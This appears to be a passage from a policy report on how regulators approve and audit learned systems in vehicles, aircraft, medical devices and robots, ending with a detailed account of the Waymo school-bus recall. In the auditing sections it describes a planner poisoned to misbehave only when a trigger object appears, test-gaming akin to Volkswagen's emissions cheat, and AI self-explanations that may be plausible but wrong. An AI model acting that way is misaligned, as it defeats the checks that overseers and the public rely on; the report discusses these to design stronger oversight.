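In both the EU and California, approval depends mostly on the argument in the documents and on how well the authority can judge it. Sidley notes that California's DMV may consult outside experts about a safety case. The EU's authority benefits from being able to direct tests itself, and the DMV from watching the same vehicles operate with increasing responsibility. The DMV can also later restrict their number, speed, location or permitted weather.

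The shuttle would also have to meet rules on dealing with emergency crews and police, which have little to do with the planner's average performance. In California, its operator must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct vehicles to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an order. If a police officer reports a traffic violation, the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

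### Learned systems in aircraft

Aviation regulators approve a learned function as part of an aircraft, and their requirements depend on how serious its failure would be. The detailed methods for machine learning are unfinished. EASA has published guidance and consulted on formal specifications, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a roadmap in 2024. Until final rules exist, an applicant must agree with the agency case by case on how to show that the function is safe.

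EASA has proposed a process called learning assurance for neural networks, which can't be checked by reading their code. For a camera system that recognises runways, the applicant first defines the operating domain, including the light, weather and approach angles, and shows that the images cover it. The training and test images must be separate. The applicant then estimates how much performance will fall on new images and checks that the network behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer, which may round numbers differently from the training computer. This evidence replaces much of the usual code analysis.

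The FAA's roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after approval, from "learning" AI, which changes during use. EASA's guidance so far assumes a fixed model. The FAA plans to start with lower-risk uses and gain experience before moving to critical ones. This is cautious, but regulators will have the least experience with AI in the functions where a mistake could bring down an airliner.

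When the Commission adopts aviation rules about AI safety components, it must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. The Omnibus extends this duty to several more parts of EU aviation law.

### Medical devices and advice to doctors

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by intended use and risk. It exempts most devices in the lowest class from review before sale. Most devices in the middle class need evidence that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which often requires no new clinical trial. Devices in the highest class generally need clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. An AI program that finds possible fractures on X-rays goes through this system much as conventional software would.

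Under a law passed in 2016, software that advises doctors is not legally a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines. It must support the decisions of a health professional, not a patient. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

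A program that suggests a different antibiotic and shows the patient's allergy and the relevant guideline could meet all four conditions. An alarm that warns of a life-threatening infection within minutes probably could not, because in the FDA's view an emergency leaves too little time for independent review. The FDA therefore treats urgent advice much as it would under the closeness principle.

The fourth condition assumes that a doctor who can check the advice will do so. The radiologists in the mammogram study had the images in front of them and still often followed wrong suggestions. A better test would measure how often doctors catch the software's mistakes. The FDA's January 2026 guidance is more lenient towards software that offers only one recommendation, which makes the quality of the doctor's review more important.

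In the EU, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs a notified body's assessment. Medical devices remain in Section A of the AI Act's list, so from August 2028 their makers will also have to meet the Act's high-risk duties. The Commission has until August 2027 to remove requirements that duplicate equally protective medical rules.

### Industrial robots and humanoids

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, grades them partly by what they can physically do. The 2025 edition has a class with lighter requirements for robots with low speed and force whose moving parts weigh no more than 10 kilograms. The class is the same whether an engineer wrote the controller or a neural network learned it. This makes sense for collisions, because a slow, light arm can do little damage whatever its software commands, but the class is less useful if the arm is holding a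 scalpel or acid.

The standard is voluntary, although laws may require manufacturers to follow it, and insurers and customers may expect them to. It covers industrial settings, so the hospital would have to use separate standards for service robots or driverless trucks.

Most of these standards are written for machines that become safe when their power is cut. A factory robot arm stops when it loses power, but a two-legged humanoid robot falls over, possibly onto someone. ISO has been developing ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Until it is finished, manufacturers have to work out for themselves how a humanoid should stop, for example by crouching before it cuts power to its legs.

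### Updates after approval

Regulators differ in how they handle learned systems, which may change every month. The FDA lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The plan describes the future changes, the tests for each one and the possible effects on patients. For example, a company could plan to retrain its heart-rhythm software on new recordings and release a version only if it detects at least 95% of the dangerous rhythms in a fixed test set. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, though a change outside the plan may need one.

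UN Regulation No. 156 requires vehicle manufacturers in the EU to have an approved system for managing software updates. If an update affects something covered by the type approval, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing it. California's permits are tied to an operating domain, so the shuttle company would need the DMV's approval to add a motorway to its route, even with the same software.

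The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but it allows a provider to plan changes in advance for systems that continue to learn. It also exempts most systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. Under the Omnibus, selling one unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. A company could sell one AI-controlled medical device in July 2028 and keep selling identical ones for years. The exemption spares existing products from a sudden change in the law, but it gives companies a reason to postpone improvements. The FDA's approach is better suited to learned systems because it rewards a company for deciding on its tests before making a change.

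### What the regimes scale by

| Regime | What makes treatment stricter | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for products | Being a safety component in a product that needs third-party assessment | High-risk duties start on 2 August 2028 |
| EU machinery law | Type of machine and, from 2027, learned safety functions | Old directive applies until 20 January 2027 |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Automated driving itself; tests depend on the operating domain | Not in force; countries can still object |
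| EU approval of automated vehicles | Full automation and the planned service | In force |
| California permits | Absence of a driver, then weight and speed | In force, with some provisions phased in |
| Aviation | Severity of a failure; in EASA's scheme, also the AI's authority | Existing certification rules apply; AI methods unfinished |
| FDA device rules | Intended use, severity, and whether a professional can review advice | In force |
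| ISO 10218 | The robot's physical capabilities and the hazards of its use | Published and voluntary |

California's rules come nearest to grading systems by how close they are to physical action, because the main steps depend on whether a driver is there to intervene. The rules then use vehicle weight and speed as rough measures of severity.

Hardly any of these regimes get stricter as more people depend on a system. The American limit of 2,500 exempted vehicles and California's power to restrict a fleet are partial exceptions. The wildfire evacuation model could therefore receive less scrutiny than a single shuttle. Annex III of the AI Act covers AI that dispatches emergency services, but it may not cover a model that only shows a commander which roads are passable.

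New kinds of machine can also fail to fit existing categories. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the new UN regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles, and that UN expert groups have concluded that urban shuttles and delivery robots may need their own category.

### A simulator sold to several industries

The largest gap concerns general-purpose simulators. One company could sell the same learned simulator to the makers of the shuttle, the hospital robot, a surgical device and a drone, even if its simulated wet floors and roads had too much grip. None of the four regimes would require the company to get approval first, because the simulator is not a vehicle, a machine, a medical device or an aircraft.

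Each regulator learns about the simulator only through its own applicants. A vehicle authority may check whether the simulator predicts how the shuttle stops, and an aviation authority may ask for tool qualification. The robot's manufacturer may assess its own machine and show nobody the simulator. If the vehicle authority discovers the friction error, it has no general duty to tell the robot's manufacturer, and it may not know that the robot exists.

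Article 25 of the AI Act requires a company that supplies tools or components used in a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access needed to comply with the Act. The Omnibus makes a breach punishable by a fine. Article 25 exempts most free, open-source tools, and a supplier could argue that a simulator used only in testing is not used "in" the final system.

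The provision also does not apply directly to vehicles, aircraft or machinery, because all three are in Section B. The Omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission must carry over into machinery law, and Article 25 is not among them. Of the four customers, only the maker of the surgical device could rely on the provision, from August 2028. The other three would have to negotiate access in their contracts, which is harder for a small robot company than for a large carmaker.

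The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models might cover a simulator that generates video from text. They would require the developer to give documentation to companies that build on the model, but not to test how accurately it simulates friction. A simulator that outputs only positions and forces would probably not count as a general-purpose model.

### Cross-sector rules or sector regulators

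The simulator provides the best argument for cross-sector rules. If it models friction incorrectly, the error affects every customer, and one competent examination could find it with less work than four. The Omnibus describes unpredictable behaviour, weak robustness and lack of transparency as risks inherent in AI, to be addressed alongside the hazards that product law already covers. Perlo and colleagues argue that existing policies for industrial robots and driverless vehicles are insufficient for AI with a body, and that rules for robots are poorly suited to highly autonomous systems that keep learning.

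The case for sector regulators is that the acceptable error depends on the use. Simulating surgery, for example, requires far more precision than simulating a shuttle's braking. Aviation and medical regulators also have inspectors, accident records and legal powers that a new AI agency would need years to acquire.

Perlo and colleagues wrote in 2025, before the Omnibus, that the AI Act and the machinery rules together created "confusing and tangled requirements", and warned that adding more rules without regard to existing ones could make robots less safe. EU lawmakers have since chosen to regulate AI in machinery through the sector's own rules, though they kept the AI Act as the reference for the level of protection. Whether this works will depend on requirements the Commission has yet to write.

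Splitting the work between common rules and sector regulators would answer most of both arguments. Common rules could cover what is the same for every customer of a simulator: what data it learned from, how it performs on standard physical measurements, which faults its maker knows about, and whom the maker must warn when someone finds another. Sector regulators would still decide how much error a shuttle or a surgical robot can tolerate. Zhang and colleagues' proposal for the United States divides the work in a similar way, but it includes no duty to warn other customers, which the hospital would need if a shuttle company discovered the friction error first.

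## Who checks the developer's evidence, before and after deployment?

A city that buys the eight-seat shuttle needs to know how the shuttle responds when a child runs out from behind a parked van. The city can't stage that situation often enough on real streets, so it has to rely on simulation. Zhang and colleagues point out that the most useful simulator is often the vendor's own, because it depends on proprietary details of the sensors, the software, the operating data and the known failures. The city may be unable to tell a robust shuttle from one that performs well only in conditions the vendor picked.

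Suppose the vendor simulates 1,000 situations, and the shuttle hits somebody in 50 of them. The vendor sends the city a report on 200 of the 950 situations that went well. Every result in the report is true, but the city can't tell from it that the shuttle failed in 5% of the simulations.

### Who runs the tests and who sets the conditions

Zhang and colleagues want someone other than the vendor both to choose the test situations and to run the tests, because one is of little use without the other. An outside laboratory that reruns the vendor's 200 situations will get 200 clean results. If the city draws 60 situations at random from the full thousand and has the vendor run them, at least one failure will turn up about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60), but the city has to trust the vendor to report it.

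Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because the test procedure was public and software in the cars recognised it. Researchers at West Virginia University drove some of the cars on ordinary roads and measured far higher emissions. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen cheated on purpose, but a developer who keeps adjusting a planner until it passes a known test can accidentally create a similar but smaller gap between how it performs in the test and how it performs in use.

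Who picks and pays the assessor also matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally hired its own auditor. For about half of the factories in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories then polluted less. The rechecks worked because anyone can measure the same chimney again, whereas rechecking a simulated crash requires access to the simulator.

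### Independence in older standards

Safety standards have long required greater independence in checking more critical software, but they deal mainly with who checks the work and much less with who chooses the test conditions.

| Standard | What needs an independent check | How the demand rises |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, aircraft software | Some of the standard's objectives | 2 of 26 objectives at level D, 5 of 62 at C, 18 of 69 at B, 30 of 71 at A |
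| IEC 61508, electronic safety systems in general | The functional safety assessment | Another person at safety integrity level 1, another organisation at level 4 |
| ISO 26262, road vehicles | The functional safety assessment | Someone from another team at level C; at D, someone outside the department's management, budget and authority over release |

Under DO-178C, an independent checker is anyone other than the person who wrote the item, even a close colleague. At its middle levels, IEC 61508 offers a choice between a separate person and a separate department (level 2), or between a separate department and a separate organisation (level 3). Complexity, new technology and a lack of experience with similar designs all favour the stricter option. All three usually apply to a learned planner, so its developer should expect the stricter option.

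DO-178C and ISO 26262 let the manufacturer's own employees do the checking, even at the top grade. Those employees know the product well, but they share an employer and a deadline with the people whose work they check.

### How the FAA lost track of MCAS

US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that the FAA at first let Boeing approve 28 of 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX. By November 2016, Boeing could approve 79 of 91.

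In March 2016 Boeing changed MCAS, the system that later pushed the nose down in both crashes, so that it could act at low speed and move the stabiliser about four times as far. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff responsible for pilot training told the inspector general that they did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, had already concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. A House of Representatives committee cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees with delegated powers who replied said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

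Delegation made sense because Boeing's engineers understood the aircraft far better than the FAA's staff could. But the FAA decided how closely to look at MCAS from an early description, and did not look harder when Boeing made the system more powerful. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it, and to check assumptions about human reactions before it delegates findings on critical design features. The hospital could write a similar rule into its contract, requiring the robot's supplier to tell the outside reviewer whenever the planner gains control over something or loses a safeguard.

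### What each check costs

Zhang and colleagues want any agency that relies on a vendor's simulator to be able to examine it, and to pair it with real-world tests. An inspector has to run a learned simulator as well as read about it. For example, she could set the hospital's floor to wet in the simulator and see whether the robot takes about 57 centimetres to stop from 1.5 metres per second. She should also ask for the calibration records and a list of every run, including the failures. Singh and colleagues give the example of a complete record of contact forces that cannot support a safety claim because the calibration file is missing. To allow inspection, the agency needs specialist staff and the vendor has to disclose some secrets, which a confidentiality agreement can only partly protect.

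Hidden scenarios are cheaper to run, but they become less reliable as the vendor repeats the test. A shuttle that fails 5% of scenarios has a 4.6% chance of passing all 60 in a set. With ten attempts, each using 60 new scenarios, its chance of passing at least once rises to 38%. The city therefore has to limit the attempts or count all of them together, and it needs a supply of new scenarios because the vendor learns from each failure. Random scenarios are also likely to miss rare triggers. Singh and colleagues describe a planner that an attacker has poisoned so that it misbehaves only when a particular object appears. If that object appears in one scenario in 10,000, a set of 60 will miss it more than 99% of the time.

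A second simulator can expose faults in the first, but somebody has to build and validate it without knowing the sensors as well as the vendor does. When the two simulators disagree, the city can't tell which is wrong until it tests the situation in the real world.

In a witnessed trial, the agency's staff choose the conditions on the day and watch. If each braking test takes 15 minutes to set up, 60 tests take about two working days. This is practical for braking but not for rare dangers, so the agency should use its physical trials where two simulators give different results or where the vendor has the least data.

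Public test sites spread the cost of the track and instruments over many buyers. The University of Michigan opened one, Mcity, in 2015, with its own streets, junctions and signals. But every developer can study a public site's layout, so the staff have to keep changing the events on it. Zhang and colleagues want federal agencies to provide test sites for their own sectors, and states to use their purchasing to support real-world testing. They also want governments to fund the underlying research, because the science for rigorous audits does not yet exist.

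### Draft schemes for outside certification

In January 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published a proposed rule to create AV STEP, a voluntary national programme for automated vehicles. Companies that joined would submit independent assessments of their safety case and safety management. Because joining would be voluntary, the programme would probably attract the companies with the least to hide.

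*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes three layers of checks for robots. The first tests the AI model, the second has an accredited outside body test the whole robot, and the third authorises one robot to do one kind of task at one site. A robot with permission to carry trays in a hospital would need separate permission to work in a private home, and its hospital record would not count as evidence for granting it. The paper is a preprint from Wybe Labs, which devised the second and third layers and could profit from them. Eide and Holt call the scheme a testable proposal, not an established certification system.

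Their paper also notes that Diligent Robotics reports more than 1.25 million autonomous hospital deliveries. That is a lot of experience, but a hospital considering buying the robots would also need to know how many collisions occurred, how often staff stepped in, and which software version was running.

### From shadow running to full service

Even a robot that passes every outside check will meet situations nobody tested. A hospital can limit the damage by introducing the robot in stages and deciding in advance what evidence it will need to move to the next stage.

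| Stage | What happens | Evidence before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | A porter pushes the cart; the planner sees the camera images and proposes commands that nobody carries out | No missed bed in 3,000 encounters (at most 1 miss in 1,000, with 95% confidence), and no late commands |
| Supervised use | The robot drives, and an attendant walks beside it with a stop button | Few interventions, and a replay of each one to see whether the robot would have hit something |
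| Narrow operating domain | The robot drives alone on dry floors, in one corridor, at half speed | No dangerous collisions, and every near miss explained |
| Gradual widening | The hospital adds one condition at a time, such as visiting hours | New evidence for that condition |

Shadow running endangers nobody, but it is an open-loop test, so it doesn't show the consequences of the planner's choices. The supervised stage does, except where the attendant steps in. The narrow domain makes failures less harmful while evidence builds up.

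Eide and Holt suggest thresholds for moving a robot out of supervised use. At one illustrative level, the robot needs at least 400 supervised hours at the site, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. It must also follow its fallback procedure correctly at least 98% of the time and have no unresolved near misses or injuries.

The intervention limit allows one intervention in 400 hours. But if the robot needs one intervention in that time, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per 100 hours, nearly five times the limit. Even with no interventions, the true rate could be as high as 0.75 per 100 hours. To show with 95% confidence that the robot meets the limit, the hospital would need 1,200 hours without any intervention. Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody has validated their figures. Their rules for withdrawing permission are more useful. A near miss or minor injury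 suspends the permission automatically, and an injury that needs treatment revokes it, so the hospital doesn't have to persuade the supplier first.

Zhu and Cai would let a system do more only where evidence shows that it can detect its failures and recover safely. Counting successes doesn't establish this, since a robot could complete 10,000 deliveries and still be unable to detect a dirty camera.

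Waymo has narrowed its operating domain at least twice in 2026. One fault could make its cars slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. The company had not finished a repair, so it tightened its weather limits and changed its maps on all affected cars by 20 April, according to a notice from NHTSA. It also paused freeway service over construction zones. According to a recall report filed with NHTSA, the software update began on 16 June and freeway service began to return on 25 June.

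### What an incident record must hold

Operators can make such decisions only if they can find out what went wrong. Zhang and colleagues call for a time-stamped record with three parts, which a Waymo car's encounter with a school bus in 2025 illustrates:

- What the system perceived: a stopped bus with flashing red lights and its stop arm out.
- What state it inferred: that the car was blocking the bus.
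- What action it took: it drove on.

Without the second part, an investigator would see a car pass a bus and might blame the cameras. The record also helps assign responsibility among the developer, the operator and the companies that supplied or assembled the parts. For example, the supplier may be responsible if the hospital robot inferred a dry floor because the supplier's sensor had failed, while the hospital may be responsible if it sent the robot out even though the sensor had correctly reported water.

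NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about the school buses, is a good model for what to request. The agency asked for video from at least 30 seconds before each violation to 30 seconds after it, along with the car's planned path and its predictions of where other road users would go. It asked for the exact software version, any exchange with remote staff, whether the car was within its operating domain, and an explanation of each decision. It also asked how many times each car had met a stopped school bus, since 20 violations in 1,000 encounters would be far worse than 20 in a million.

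Zhu and Cai argue that people should check whether an agent succeeded using evidence other than the agent's own account. An explanation that software writes after an accident may be plausible but wrong, so the raw recordings matter more.

Recording everything is expensive and intrusive. If the hospital robot's cameras produce 30 megabits a second, a 16-hour day yields 216 gigabytes of video of patients, while a minute around an incident takes 225 megabytes. Saving only incidents requires a rule for what counts as one. A rule based on contact alone would miss cases like Waymo's school-bus violations, none of which involved a collision.

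### The Waymo school-bus recall

The school-bus fault came from a software update, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed by Waymo, explains. The main events were:

- **20 August 2025:** Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. Most of the rollout came in mid-September.
- **22 September:** A car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had folded. Waymo's own monitoring found the event.
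- **17 October:** NHTSA opened an investigation. Its opening document, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, cites a media report about a car in Atlanta on the same day in September.
- **30 October:** Waymo's engineers had found a cause, and a company committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule.
- **5 to 17 November:** After what the filing calls successful validation, Waymo installed the fix across the fleet.
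- **10 December:** Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

The cars already had a rule to get out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly identify itself as blocking the bus and move. The fault appeared only when the new predictor and the unchanged rule worked together during a long enough wait, so tests of the predictor alone could have shown better forecasts without revealing it. The filing does not describe the tests run before the August release, but they evidently missed this combination. A closed-loop test, repeated for every release, that made the car wait until the arm folded would have had a good chance of catching it.

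The August update may not explain every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six violations there since May 2025, and any that happened before the update must have had another cause.

The first known event and the end of the rollout were eight weeks apart. If Waymo's fleet drove 2 million miles a week, as the newspaper reports, it covered about 16 million miles in that time.

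Austin's school district counted 19 violations, and The Robot Report says five came after Waymo had assured the district of a fix. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether Waymo had done so. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined to suspend service because it considered its fixes sufficient. It later responded more strongly to floods and freeway construction, where it restricted its cars first.

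On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings. The car's system prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers did not set a high standard, but the assistant's answer made the outcome worse because stopping had been correct.

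The fix had dealt with cars that moved because their software classified them as being in the way. A test of that behaviour would not show what happens when a remote assistant gives a wrong answer. The children's safety depends on no car passing the bus, whatever the reason, so the test has to include the remote staff, the screen they see and the delay in their video.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports about two dozen school bus incidents in Austin by January, when the NTSB opened its investigation. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes one more on 25 March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Such an investigation is thorough but far too slow to protect children from a fault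 in the current software.

In November 2026, NHTSA began to check the fix itself. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

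That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because schools close for the summer and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and reports it. The bus in the January case had its own cameras, which gave investigators footage that did not come from Waymo. NHTSA could combine such footage with the number of encounters it asked Waymo for. If the cars met 3,000 stopped buses in a row without passing one, NHTSA could be 95% confident that the violation rate was below one in 1,000, provided the software stayed the same throughout.
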